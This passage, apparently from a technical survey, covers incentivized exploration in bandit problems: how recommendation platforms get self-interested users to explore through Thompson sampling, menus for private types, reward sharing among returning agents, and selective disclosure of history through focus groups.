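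To get near this minimum, the platform has to increase exploration over time, which a constant ε does not do. In the running example, E[G⁺] rises from 0.08 to 0.60 once the platform knows both rewards, and the limit on ε for an arbitrary target rises from about 4% to 19%. The *exponential exploration* algorithm of Sellke and Slivkins uses such gains before exploration is complete. With some probability p, the platform has already collected a batch of results for the new action, but users don't know whether it has. If it has, it uses the results to recommend the new action mainly when that is worthwhile. Users' average gain from this makes up for additional exploration when the platform has no batch yet. This raises p by a fixed percentage with each batch, so p grows exponentially. If p starts at one in a million and grows by 10% per batch, it reaches 1 after about 145 batches.

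The time needed to try every action grows only in proportion to the number of actions if each has some chance of being better than the highest prior mean. Otherwise it can grow exponentially. Suppose a new restaurant has a success rate of at most 0.6, while diners expect 0.7 from each of many others. To accept the new one, a diner must believe that none of the others has a higher expected success rate, and so must expect the average across the others to be 0.6 or less. With many independent restaurants, that average is very unlikely to be so far below 0.7.

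### Actions that share components

Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration*, study problems in which each action is a set of components and the platform observes a reward for each component in the chosen set. For example, a driver chooses a route made up of several roads. Twenty roads can form thousands of routes, so collecting results for every route would be impractical. Hu and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is BIC once the platform has enough results for each component, and that the number needed grows only polynomially with the number of components. The result requires beliefs about different components to be independent, but allows beliefs about routes to be correlated, since two routes may share a road.

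Collecting the initial results is harder. In a standard special case, the number of users that the algorithms of Hu and colleagues need grows exponentially with the number of components d, and in general the exponent grows like d³. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) extends exponential exploration to such problems, which reduces the number of users needed at this stage.

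Sellke also studies linear problems, in which a list of d numbers describes each action, such as a hotel's price, size and distance from the beach. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and nobody knows the weights. One guest's experience therefore gives information about every hotel. The earlier proof relied on independence, so it does not apply here. Sellke instead assumes that the prior is uniform over a convex region of possible weights that is neither too flat nor too elongated, and that the actions are not too close together.

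What the platform needs here is varied data. A thousand visits to similar hotels might reveal nothing about the value of being near the beach. If A1, A2, ... are the vectors that describe the chosen actions, the requirement is that the smallest eigenvalue of

A1 A1ᵀ + A2 A2ᵀ + ...

exceeds a threshold, which means that users have explored every direction. Thompson sampling is BIC when this threshold is roughly d⁴, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the geometry. But two results that hold for independent actions fail. Thompson sampling can be BIC for the first user and not for the second, and Sellke gives a natural example in which collecting the initial data takes exponentially many users in d.

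Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, show that this second obstacle disappears if the available actions form a smooth shape. They study the unit ball, where users can choose any combination of features up to a fixed total size. The best action points in the direction of the expected weights, so even slight evidence changes it slightly. In the exponential example, the set of actions has corners, and if the best action is at a corner, slight evidence doesn't move it, so users keep doing what they did before.

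The algorithm uses this sensitivity to explore one new direction after another:

1. Users take the action that looks best under the prior until the platform has measured its direction well.
2. The platform sets up a random event that depends on its records. It chooses the probabilities so that, if a user knows only that the event has happened, the expected weights in all the explored directions are zero. Such a user has no reason to prefer those directions and will accept a new one.
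3. The event may be rare, so a result from this step gives only faint evidence about the new direction. But it is enough for the next recommendation to lean slightly that way.
4. Results from the slightly tilted action make the evidence stronger, and the platform can at least double the tilt. It continues until it has explored the new direction properly.

Even if the tilt starts at one in a million, twenty doublings are enough. The rare event's probability is often exponentially small in d, but the total number of users depends on it only through its logarithm and so remains polynomial in d. The prior must give every direction some chance of being valuable, and users' uncertainty about the weights must be neither negligible nor enormous.

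Schiffer and Sellke combine this initial stage with Thompson sampling and get low regret from start to finish, but the result is only approximately BIC, meaning that a user might gain slightly by disobeying. They expect the method to extend to other smooth shapes. The theorem doesn't cover a finite list of hotels because such a list is not smooth in this sense.

### Recommendations that carry more information

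Users often want to know more than which action to take. The revelation argument implies that longer messages can't increase exploration in the basic model, but it doesn't settle whether a platform can give users more information and still have them follow its recommendations. Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur (2024) show in *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* that a platform can do this by changing one step of Thompson sampling.

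Thompson sampling draws a possible set of average rewards, the *sampled model*, and tells the user which action is best in it. In *filtered posterior sampling*, the platform passes the sampled model through a fixed and publicly known rule, which turns it into a message. Suppose the sampled success rates of three restaurants are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The rule could produce any of these messages:

- the name of the first restaurant, as in ordinary Thompson sampling
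- a ranking of all three
- the three sampled numbers themselves, if only finitely many models are possible

None of these messages reveals the history, since the ranking comes from a random draw, not from the restaurants' average ratings. The draw is still informative because, given the platform's data, the sampled model has the same probability distribution as the true one. With plenty of data, the two are probably close, so the sampled rates rank the restaurants in nearly the same order as the true rates.

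More detailed messages require more initial data. The user must be willing to obey after every possible message, so the margin by which the recommended action is better must be large enough in each case. Let κ be the smallest such margin if the message were based on the true rewards, and let δ now be the probability of the rarest message. When all users have the same preferences, Kalvit and colleagues find that of order log(2/δ)/κ² initial results per action are enough. A ranking of K actions has K! possible values, and neighbouring actions may differ only slightly. If every average reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a ranking requires of order K³ log K results per action. Sellke and Slivkins's bound for a bare recommendation under the same prior is of order log K. With ten actions, the first rate is a thousand times the second, ignoring constants.

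The same analysis covers correlated priors, where the proof that relies on independence fails, and some cases where the platform can't observe users' preferences. Kalvit and colleagues also show that a few other standard bandit algorithms become BIC with enough initial data, although posterior sampling does better in their analysis.

Their guarantee relies only on the initial data, so it holds even if some users who arrive after the initial stage ignore their recommendations. The platform then learns from different actions than it had planned, but the next user still does best to follow the advice.

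## Outside information, private preferences and returning users

The revelation argument requires the platform to predict how each user would respond to a longer message. That is difficult if some drivers have heard about the back road from friends, some diners are vegan, and regular customers remember past visits. Sometimes a longer message makes up for the information the platform lacks, but in several cases it is unnecessary or useless.

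### Users who may have seen the history

Chakarov and colleagues study an example with deterministic rewards. Action 1 pays a fixed amount R1, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Action 2 pays everyone 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise pays everyone 0. The prior means are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first user takes action 1. Each later user has a 50% chance of seeing the whole history before choosing.

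If nobody saw the history, exploration would be quick. The platform would send user 2 to action 2 whenever R1 was below 0.799, because R1 then averages 0.3995, just below action 2's average. If R1 was higher, it would send user 3 to action 2 instead. User 3 would accept because "choose 2" could also mean that user 2 had tried action 2 and received 1.

This plan still works if the platform can tell which users are informed. The platform recommends to informed users whatever they would choose anyway, and resumes the plan when the next uninformed user arrives.

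Now suppose the platform can't tell which users are informed. If R1 is 0.6, an informed user knows that action 1 pays 0.6 and action 2 pays 0.4 on average, so they refuse to explore. Chakarov and colleagues require a recommendation to be acceptable to every user who might receive it, whatever that user has learned elsewhere. Under this rule, the platform can't send anyone to explore action 2 unless R1 is below 0.4. With probability 0.24, R1 is above 0.4 and action 2 pays 1, and every user then gets 0.3 less on average than they could have. Regret is therefore at least 0.072 per user, however many users arrive.

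The revelation argument fails at its second step, where the platform works out which action the user would take, because that action now depends on something the platform can't see.

Chakarov and colleagues then prove that a platform can avoid linear regret if it may send any message it likes and users may refuse its recommendations. After an empty first message, every message in their policy names one action, without statistics or explanations. The platform follows the plan for uninformed users. If someone ignores a recommendation, the platform disregards that round and repeats the recommendation to the next user until somebody follows it. This takes two attempts on average, since half of all users are uninformed.

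The successful messages contain no more information than the ones that failed, but the platform no longer needs everyone to obey them. In effect, "choose 2" now means "choose 2 unless you have seen the history and prefer action 1", so informed users can refuse while uninformed users explore.

The published proof overlooks one complication. It treats a repeated recommendation as if it were as attractive as the first, but the platform repeats "choose 2" only after an informed user has refused it, which means that R1 is above 0.4. An uninformed user 3 who reads "choose 2" could be in any of four situations:

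| Situation | Probability | Average gain from obeying |
|---|---|---|
| R1 is below 0.4, and user 2 tried action 2 and received 1 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| R1 is between 0.4 and 0.799, and user 2 tried action 2 and received 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| R1 is between 0.4 and 0.799, and user 2 was informed and refused | 0.20 | -0.20 |
| R1 is above 0.799, and nobody has tried action 2 | 0.20 | -0.50 |

These add up to about +0.02 when weighted by their probabilities, so user 3 still obeys and the theorem holds. Later users gain more, but user 3's margin is small, and user 3 would refuse if more than about 64% of users were informed.

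A slower policy works for any share of informed users below 100%. The platform sends user 2 to action 2 only if R1 is below 0.4, and even an informed user accepts that recommendation. From user 3 onwards, the platform recommends the better action if it knows both rewards, and otherwise recommends action 2 with probability 0.7. Uninformed users gain at least 0.128 from cases where action 2 has already yielded a reward of 1, and lose at most 0.126 from exploring, so they follow the recommendation. If 99% of users are informed, somebody explores after about 143 attempts on average.

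Chakarov and colleagues point out that if all users see the history, they all take action 1 whenever R1 is above 0.4, regardless of the message. The loss is 0.072 per user, the same as under full revelation, and the platform can't prevent it because users get the history from someone else.

The informed users in this example know nothing that the platform doesn't. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, study users who each have a private signal. A planner chooses what to disclose to them and can pay them based on their choices. Brandl and colleagues prove that if learning is inefficient without a planner, no combination of disclosure and payments can make it efficient on a finite budget. They measure efficiency by the total expected loss over all users, so the result does not rule out an average loss that shrinks towards zero.

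### Ties and differing priors

If earlier users acted on outside information, later users may be unable to assign probabilities to the earlier users' choices. Chakarov and colleagues therefore make the weaker assumption that users avoid *dominated* actions. An action is dominated if some other action is at least as good on average in every scenario the user considers possible, and better in at least one. A scenario consists of a prior over rewards and a reasonable way for earlier users to have behaved. With only one scenario, avoiding dominated actions means maximising expected reward and breaking ties in any way.

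Suppose action 1 always pays 0.5, and action 2 pays a fixed amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so both have an expected payoff of 0.5. If indifferent users follow the platform's recommendation, the platform sends the first user to action 2 and immediately learns what it pays. If they break ties arbitrarily, the first user may take either action, and the second user can't know how likely each choice was.

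Chakarov and colleagues solve this by having the platform send the second user a number. If the first user took action 2, the number is that action's reward. Otherwise, it is a random number between 0.5 and 1. A second user who sees 0.8 infers that either action 2's reward is 0.8 or nobody has tried it and its expected reward is still 0.5. Action 2 is at least as good as action 1 in both cases and better in one, so the second user takes it, and the platform then knows both rewards.

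A bare recommendation would work as well here. The platform could say "choose 1" if the first user found that action 2 pays less than 0.5, and "choose 2" otherwise. After "choose 2", action 2 is worth either 0.75 or 0.5 on average, so action 1 is again dominated. In all the examples where Chakarov and colleagues succeed with users who avoid only dominated actions, the platform could replace every message after the first with the name of an action.

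Different priors do no harm in one of their examples. Users know that one action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but not which is which. The first user can reasonably take either action. All later users then agree on what to do next, whatever their priors, because 1 is the most any action can pay and 0 is the least.

In another example, differing priors make exploration impossible unless users defer to the platform:

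| Action | Reward under the first prior | Reward under the second prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 or 0.55, equally likely | 0.25 or 0.55, equally likely |

Suppose users obey any recommendation that isn't dominated. The platform sends the first user to action 3. If that action pays 0.25, the platform sends the second user to action 1, which reveals which prior is right. But each of the other actions pays nothing under one of the priors, so neither dominates action 3, and users who avoid only dominated actions could all stay with it. If they do, the platform never gets any evidence about actions 1 and 2, and no message can supply it. Action 3 pays 0.25 half of the time, and every user then loses 0.25.

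Chakarov and colleagues conclude that neither approach dominates the other. Recommendations to obedient users succeed in the last example, where unrestricted messages to independent users fail, and the reverse is true when half of all users have seen the history. However, this comparison changes both the messages and the users' behaviour, and only the behaviour matters in these examples. Using essentially the revelation argument, they prove that if users have no outside information, the platform can turn any policy for independent users into a recommendation policy for obedient users with no more regret.

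They also show that a little inertia can greatly reduce users' payoffs. Suppose users don't switch actions for an expected gain of less than 0.01. Action 1 pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, and action 2 pays either 0.495 or 0.5025. Users could take action 2 forever, because action 1 is worth 0.5 on average and no message can change that while nobody has tried it. But action 1 pays 1 half of the time, so each user loses about 0.25 on average because of this inertia. This is a worst case, since users with the same inertia could also start with action 1.

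### When the platform cannot see what users like

Private preferences cause a similar problem, but here naming a single action isn't enough. A vegan and a meat-eater may draw opposite conclusions from the same records, so the platform would have to name a different restaurant for each.

*Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) studies users who each have a *type*, such as vegan or meat-eater. Rewards depend on the type, the action and an unknown state of the world. If the platform can't see a user's type, it sends a *menu* that lists an action for every type, such as "vegans should try the new restaurant and everyone else should go to the old one". The policy is BIC if users of every type want to follow the entry for their type.

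This repairs the second step of the revelation argument. The platform can't predict what a particular user would do after a longer message, but it can predict what a vegan or a meat-eater would do, and the menu lists both. The averaging step then works for each type separately. The drawback is a larger number of messages. With three restaurants and ten types, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible menus, and each one the platform uses has to satisfy every type.

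A platform can use menus to tell users what to do, but it doesn't learn from them who took each action. Immorlica and colleagues show how much this can matter with an example, adapted here to restaurants. A town is equally likely to be vegan-friendly or meat-loving, and half of all diners are vegans.

| Town | Diner | Old restaurant | New restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan-friendly | Vegan | 3 | 4 |
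| Vegan-friendly | Meat-eater | 2 | 0 |
| Meat-loving | Vegan | 2 | 0 |
| Meat-loving | Meat-eater | 3 | 4 |

At first, every diner expects 2.5 from the old restaurant and 2 from the new one, so everyone goes to the old one. If the platform sees that a vegan's meal there was worth 3, it can infer that the town is vegan-friendly and send later vegans to the new restaurant. If it sees the 3 but not whether the diner is vegan, it learns nothing about the town, because half of all meals at the old restaurant are worth 3 in either kind of town. Even after a million meals, it has no evidence that could get anyone to try the new restaurant, so diners keep averaging 2.5 when they could average 3.

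The example works only if the two types are equally common. If 60% of diners were vegans, 60% of meals at the old restaurant would be worth 3 in a vegan-friendly town and only 40% in a meat-loving one, so the platform could tell the towns apart after a few dozen meals, though with 51% vegans it would need thousands.

Immorlica and colleagues compare three cases, all with rewards that don't vary from visit to visit. In the first two, the benchmark for each type is the best action that any BIC policy could get that type to try.

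| When the platform learns the type | Message | What a policy can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Before it recommends (*public* types) | One action | The benchmark, minus a loss that does not grow with the number of users T |
| After it recommends (*reported* types) | A menu | The same benchmark, but exploration takes longer |
| Never (*private* types) | A menu | A benchmark that is never higher and sometimes lower, minus a loss that grows like log T |

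For private types, the result also requires users to follow a recommendation that might be slightly worse for them than another action.

Surprisingly, reported types do as well as public ones, even though the platform knows no more about the current user than it does with private types. The platform guesses each user's type at random. The menu's entry for the guessed type is whatever the public-types policy would recommend next. The other entries are the best actions given what everyone can already infer from that recommendation, so the menu reveals nothing more than that recommendation does. The user then reports their type, for example in a survey after the meal. The platform ignores the round unless its guess was right, so with ten types, exploration takes about ten times as long.

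Users have no reason to lie in such a survey, because they already have their recommendation, but they may if the platform asks first. Hu and Duan (2025), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts*, give the example of patients in an adaptive clinical trial who misreport a history of allergies to avoid the less established treatment. In their model, the system assigns the treatment after the patient reports, and patients can see its records and assignment rule. A patient will claim someone else's profile if that raises the chance of getting the treatment that looks best for them. Hu and Duan prove that Thompson sampling can then have linear regret, because the false reports keep it from learning which treatment suits whom.

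Their remedy makes the smallest changes to Thompson sampling's probabilities for each profile that leave no patient with anything to gain from lying, while keeping each treatment's overall share the same. Such changes always exist, because the system can at worst pool the profiles that would imitate one another and give them all the same probabilities. Regret then grows only logarithmically. Trials that ignore the reports when they explore also give patients no reason to lie, but their regret grows like T^(2/3).

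Variety among users can help or hurt exploration, depending on what the platform knows about their types. With public or reported types, adding a new type can only increase what the platform is able to explore, since users of one type may try something because of another type's results. With private types, adding a new type can reduce what the platform is able to explore. For example, if only vegans lived in the town, one meal at the old restaurant would reveal which kind of town it was.

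Immorlica and colleagues' policy for private types mainly serves to prove that the benchmark is achievable. Kalvit and colleagues point out that it is inefficient and requires deterministic rewards. Their own method, filtered posterior sampling, also handles private types but allows noisy rewards. The platform announces in advance how each type should translate a message into an action, so every message implies a menu of one action per type. For example, if the message describes how good each restaurant is for vegan and for meat dishes, diners can work out which restaurant is recommended for them.

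### Users who can see one another

Users may also learn about the history by watching other people choose. In *Economic Recommendation Systems*, Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015) assume that users see some earlier users' actions but not their rewards. Seeing actions alone can be enough to stop exploration.

In the running example, where action 2 is worth 0 on average, the threshold policy sends user 2 to action 2 if R1 is at most 1, and user 3 if R1 is between 1 and 2.46. User 3 normally accepts the recommendation because "choose 2" could also mean that user 2 tried action 2 and found it better. But if user 3 saw user 2 take action 1, user 3 knows that R1 is between 1 and 2.46 and refuses. User 4 can make the same inference from user 3's choice, and so can everyone later. Exploration ends with user 2, and in two thirds of cases nobody ever tries action 2. *Recommendation Systems and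 Self Motivated Users* (2018) makes the same point about earlier schemes in general, which fail even if each user sees only the previous user's action.

The averaging step of the revelation argument fails here, because what users have seen lets them rule out the good cases that lead to the recommendation "choose 2".

Bahar and colleagues repair this by changing who explores. They start with a policy that is slower than the threshold policy but easier to adapt. Every explorer's recommendation relies on the same good cases, those in which R1 is below 0, and adds a different slice of bad ones. In the running example, the slices end at √1, √2, √3 and so on:

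- User 2 tries action 2 if R1 is below 1.
- User 3 tries it if R1 is below 0 or between 1 and 1.41.
- User 4 tries it if R1 is below 0 or between 1.41 and 1.73.

The last slice ends at √25 = 5, so there are 25 explorers, compared with five under the threshold policy. But no explorer's willingness to explore depends on what an earlier one discovered, so the platform can spread them out.

The recommender picks explorers so that none of them can see each other and nobody else sees two of them. Until exploration is over, it tells everyone else to take action 1. If each user and the next can see each other, every third user can be an explorer, and exploration ends with user 74. If each user has up to d friends, exploration takes at most about 48 × d² users in this example. Out of a million users, that is 4,800 if each has ten friends and 480,000, or nearly half, if each has a hundred.

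This repair depends heavily on how users break ties. Suppose user 3 is not an explorer and sees user 2 take action 2. Both now believe that R1 averages 0, so both are indifferent between the two actions. The policy needs each to follow the platform's recommendation, which is action 2 for user 2 and action 1 for user 3. The platform can't fix this by making action 2 slightly better for user 2, because user 3 would then prefer it too.

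A few users with very many friends would leave the platform with too few places for explorers. Bahar and colleagues handle these users with a longer message that names an action and says whether exploration is over. A well-connected user who reads that it is over knows that the recommendation is based on both rewards, whatever they have seen others do. The platform also divides the good cases into portions and starts a new portion each time a well-connected user arrives, so that this user's choice can't reveal whether the current portion applies. The average loss approaches zero if at most N^β of the N users have more than N^α friends and 2α + β is below 1.

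If everyone sees everyone's actions, the first person to try action 2 knows that nobody has tried it before, and so will try it only if R1 averages 0 or less given the message. This holds for every possible first explorer, so whatever messages are sent, R1 must average 0 or less over all the cases in which anyone explores. In the running example, the largest such set of cases is R1 up to 1, which has a probability of one third. Full revelation leads to exploration with half that probability.

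If users see the previous user's reward as well as the action, even that advantage disappears. User 2 learns R1 and refuses to explore if it is above 0. User 3 then learns R1 from user 2, and so on, so the outcome is the same as under full revelation. This argument assumes that users know their place in line, because otherwise "choose 2" might rest on an earlier user's discovery. Chakarov and colleagues report that Bahar and co-authors studied this kind of visibility in 2019.

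### Users who stay and learn

A returning user knows their own past results, and no platform can take that outside information away. In the running example, a driver who has taken the main road knows R1 exactly. If R1 is 2 and nobody has tried the back road, no recommendation can convince the driver that trying it is worthwhile for today's journey alone.

But returning users also care about their later journeys. This driver would lose 2 on average by trying the back road but gain an expected 0.45 on each later journey, so trying it is worthwhile if at least five more journeys remain. The driver would still prefer someone else to try it first. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) cites Bolton and Harris (1999), who found that people explore too little when they share all their information, because each waits for the others.

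The revelation argument assumes that users care only about their immediate reward. Returning users also value future information, which a platform can offer in exchange for exploration. Suppose ten hospitals face ten untested treatments. The platform could assign each hospital one treatment to test and share the other nine results with it only if it runs the test.

Barnea and colleagues turn this idea into a mechanism called CAOS, for a group whose members all face the same problem and choose in every round. There are no payments or contracts. In each round, every member compares what it can expect from staying in the group with what it can expect alone. If staying is no better, it leaves for good. The others then proceed as follows:

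1. Each takes the action that a shared bandit algorithm assigns to it.
2. Each shows the others which action it took.
3. Those who took their assigned action exchange their rewards.
4. Each passes on all the rewards it has received, so that all remaining members have the same information.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is essential. If members exchanged rewards first, one of them could take the action that looked best, collect everyone else's results and then leave. Instead, the others discover the deviation before sharing their own results, and exclude that member from then on.

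Following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium, so no member can gain by deviating alone. Barnea and colleagues also prove that each member's regret is no greater than if everyone followed the shared algorithm without question, provided the algorithm treats all members alike. With Thompson sampling, the bound on each member's regret falls with the square root of the group's size. Each hospital in a group of a hundred would therefore have a bound one tenth as high as that of a hospital working alone.

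The messages in CAOS contain complete results, so they are much closer to full revelation than to a bare recommendation. Full revelation failed in the basic model because users received the records whatever they did, and then left. In CAOS, members lose access if they don't explore, and they stay long enough for that loss to matter. Barnea and colleagues don't show that complete results are necessary, and a platform that held all the data might achieve something similar by withholding its recommendations from users who ignored them.

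CAOS also needs proof of what each member did. Members can withhold their results, but Barnea and colleagues assume they can't forge them, for example because the environment signs each result. A hospital could perhaps meet this condition with audited records, but a diner who writes a review usually can't prove what the meal was like.

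## Showing each user part of the history

A platform can show each user genuine results from some earlier users and withhold the rest. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) prove that a platform can learn almost as fast this way as if it could order users to take particular actions, even if users do little more than compare average ratings. In their model, every result is either good or bad, and each action has a fixed success rate between 1/3 and 2/3.

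### Choosing the records before any results arrive

Immorlica and colleagues require the platform to decide, before the first user arrives, whose results each user will see. Diner 500 might see the results of every fifth diner, or of the first hundred, whatever those results turn out to be. If the platform instead chose reviews after reading them, it could show only the good meals at the restaurant it wanted people to try, and diners who suspected this would have to ask why they were seeing those reviews and not others.

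This rule alone isn't enough. Suppose diner 3 can see that diner 2 went to restaurant B, but can't see the review by diner 1 that led to this choice. Diner 3 might then guess that diner 1 had a bad meal at restaurant A. So the platform must also make sure that anyone who sees a user's result sees everything that user saw. If S(t) is the set of earlier users whose results user t sees, then

if s is in S(t), all of S(s) is in S(t).

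With both rules in place, users can read the records at face value, as if someone had fixed the list of visits in advance. To see why, let μ stand for the unknown success rates. The probability of a set of records is a product that contains, for each user s in the set,

Pr(choice of s | records that s saw) × Pr(result of s | choice of s, μ).

The probability of user s's choice does not depend on μ, because s didn't know μ and the reader can see all the records that s saw. This probability therefore cancels in Bayes' rule, and only the results affect what the reader should believe. A diner doesn't need to know how the platform grouped its users or what it showed the others.

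### How users respond to the records

Each user estimates the success rate of every action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Immorlica and colleagues restrict these estimates according to N, the number of results the user sees for an action:

- If N is zero, the estimate is at least 1/3.
- If N is at least 1 but below a fixed number N_est, the estimate can be anything.
- If N is N_est or more, the estimate differs from the average result by less than 1/(16√N).

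The number N_est reflects how firm users' initial opinions are. Someone who distrusts Italian restaurants may ignore the first few good reviews of one, but must accept the average rating once there are N_est reviews. Users can have different initial opinions, and the platform doesn't have to know them. It only needs an upper limit on N_est, because that limit determines how large its groups must be.

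Users have to know the prior and the messaging policy to interpret a bare recommendation. A user who sees part of the history only has to believe that nobody selected the records for their content, and that the records include everything that the earlier users in them saw.

The assumption is stricter for users who see many results, allowing them only mild optimism or pessimism. If a diner sees 100 reviews with an average of 0.60, their estimate must lie between about 0.594 and 0.606, while a 95% confidence interval from the same reviews would run from 0.50 to 0.70.

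Some Bayesian users also fit the assumption. If diners start out considering every success rate equally likely, their posterior mean approaches the average rating as reviews accumulate. A short calculation shows that they meet the condition with N_est = 252.

### Focus groups

The simplest policy divides the early users into many small *focus groups*. Each member sees only the results of earlier members of the same group. All users who arrive after the focus groups see the full history.

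Inside a group, users make the same greedy choices as under full revelation, and nobody explores on purpose. But some groups by chance get poor results from the action that looked better, so they try the other one.

Suppose diners expect a success rate of 0.60 at restaurant A and 0.55 at restaurant B. Once a restaurant has a review, they judge it by its average rating instead. The true rates are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. Each group has three members, and ties go to A.

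| First meals at A | Probability | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.50 | The second diner sees an average of 0 for A and tries B. |
| Good, then bad | 0.25 | The third diner sees an average of 0.5 for A and tries B. |
| Good, then good | 0.25 | All three diners go to A. |

Three quarters of the groups try B, although every diner started out preferring A. Each group eats an average of 1.95 meals at A and 1.05 at B, so with 100 groups, later diners see about 195 results for A and 105 for B. B then has the higher average rating about 95% of the time.

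If the same 300 diners stood in a single line and each saw the full history of earlier meals, one bad meal at B could end exploration. Once A had served one good meal, its average would always stay above B's average of 0.

Pooling the groups' records also removes a bias. Groups leave A after bad luck there, so they rarely collect the results that would correct a low rating. Averaging the groups' separate ratings for A would give later diners about 0.38. The pooled records count every meal equally, which brings A's rating close to its true value of 0.5.

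The general proof uses groups of (K - 1) × N_est + 1 members, where K is the number of actions. If every result in a group is bad, which happens with a probability of at least 1/3 raised to the size of the group, its members must have tried every action. Otherwise, they would have taken some action more than N_est times. But after N_est bad results, the estimate for that action is below 1/16, while the estimate for an untried action is at least 1/3, so the next member would have switched. In the restaurant example, N_est is 1, so groups of two would be large enough.

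To choose the number of focus groups, the platform has to balance two losses. If N users are in focus groups, they can lose up to N in total. The pooled averages then have errors of order 1/√N, so the T users in the whole line can lose about T/√N. With a million users, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two losses add up as follows:

| Users in focus groups | Loss in the groups | Loss afterwards | Total |
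|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 33,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 103,000 |

The best number of focus-group members is of order T^(2/3). Immorlica and colleagues use T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3) groups and prove that regret grows no faster than the same expression. In the example with 10,000 focus-group members, 99% of users see the full history, and showing it to them works because the platform kept the early users apart.

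The groups have to be separate. A few early celebrities may settle on the worse restaurant by chance, and if everybody can see their experiences, everyone else may follow. Members of a group also have to arrive one after another. Suppose reviews appear with a delay, so that the first hundred members all go to A without seeing each other's results. If A's true rate is 0.65, the chance that its average rating is below 0.55 is 35% after one meal but less than 3% after a hundred, so the group will probably never try B.

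Immorlica and colleagues show that members of a focus group can also see the histories of a few outsiders, such as friends and relatives, without harm, as long as different groups don't see the same outsiders.

### Exploring more when the actions are close

Focus groups explore the same amount whatever they find. If one restaurant is far better than the other, a few dozen results for each would be enough, and most of the 10,000 focus-group members explore unnecessarily. Slivkins notes that algorithms with a fixed exploration schedule can't achieve a better regret rate than about T^(2/3). To improve on that rate, a platform must explore less when the difference is obvious, but this platform has already fixed who sees what.

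Immorlica and colleagues solve this for two actions by adding a level between the focus groups and everyone else. The platform sorts the focus groups into batches and assigns a block of new users to each batch. Users in a block see all the records from their batch, but not one another's results. All later users see the full history.

Suppose each batch contains 2,500 results for each restaurant. The difference between the two average ratings then has a standard error of about 0.014. If the true success rates differ by 0.1, the better restaurant is ahead in practically every batch, so users in all the blocks choose it. If they differ by only 0.005, the worse restaurant is ahead in about 36% of batches. With ten batches, there is a 99% chance that each restaurant is ahead in at least one, so the blocks test both restaurants on a large scale. Users therefore explore more when more exploration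 is needed, without the platform changing its plan.

The regret rate follows from a similar balance to the one before. Let T1 be the number of focus groups in a batch and T2 the number of users in a block. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

- If the difference between the actions is large, only members of focus groups make mistakes, at a cost of about T1.
- If the difference is below 1/√T1, the blocks also make mistakes, at a cost of up to T2/√T1.
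- If the difference is below 1/√T2, even users who see everything can't identify the better action, at a cost of up to T/√T2.

The three regret terms are equal when T1 is T^(4/7) and T2 is T^(6/7), which makes each one T^(4/7). With logarithmic factors included, Immorlica and colleagues prove a regret rate of T^(4/7) × log T. The number of batches grows like log T, so when the two actions are close, each is very likely to be ahead in at least one batch.

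### Interlaced levels

Further levels improve the rate again because each can handle a smaller range of differences between the actions. The table omits constants and logarithms. Its sizes are the number of focus groups in a first-level group and the number of users in a group on each later level. The last level contains all remaining users.

| Levels | Group sizes before the last level | Regret rate | Rate for a million users |
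|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7), T^(6/7) | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15), T^(12/15), T^(14/15) | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31), T^(24/31), T^(28/31), T^(30/31) | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |

As the number of levels grows, the rate approaches √T, which is 1,000 for a million users. About log log T levels are enough to reach √T up to logarithmic factors. √T is the best possible worst-case rate, even for a platform that can dictate users' choices.

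Connecting the levels is difficult. In a simple tree, each group would read the records of σ groups on the level below, and no two groups would share any. Five levels with σ = 10 would then require 10,000 groups on the first level, all made up of users who know very little.

Immorlica and colleagues avoid this by letting groups share old records. Each level's groups are much larger than the previous level's, so the chance differences between what two groups see come almost entirely from the newest records. Two groups can therefore share all their older records and still reach different conclusions. Sharing reduces the number of ordinary groups to σ² per level, however many levels there are.

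Each group has a label (u, v), where u and v run from 1 to σ. Group (u, v) reads groups (v, 1) to (v, σ) on the previous level, and everything from the levels before that. When σ is 2, the connections are:

| Group | Reads these groups on the previous level |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 2) |
| (1, 2) and (2, 2) | (2, 1) and (2, 2) |

Suppose A is ahead in the records that groups (1, 1) and (2, 1) read, and B is ahead in the records that groups (1, 2) and (2, 2) read. The first two groups then test A, and the other two test B. Every group on the next level reads the results of one group that tested A and one that tested B, so it gets new results for both restaurants.

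The difference can also be too small for all groups to agree but too large to guarantee that both actions get tested. To handle these cases, each group from the second level on has a companion group about σ times as large. Users in the companion group see the same records as the original group, but only users at least two levels later see the companion group's results. By then, there are enough results to identify the better action.

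A second version uses more levels, and its group sizes grow by a factor of σ⁴ from one level to the next. Its regret is of order 1/Δ or √T, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best success rates. The platform doesn't need to know Δ. The number of results user t sees is at least t divided by a power of log T, so only early users see very small samples.

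### What a platform gains in trust

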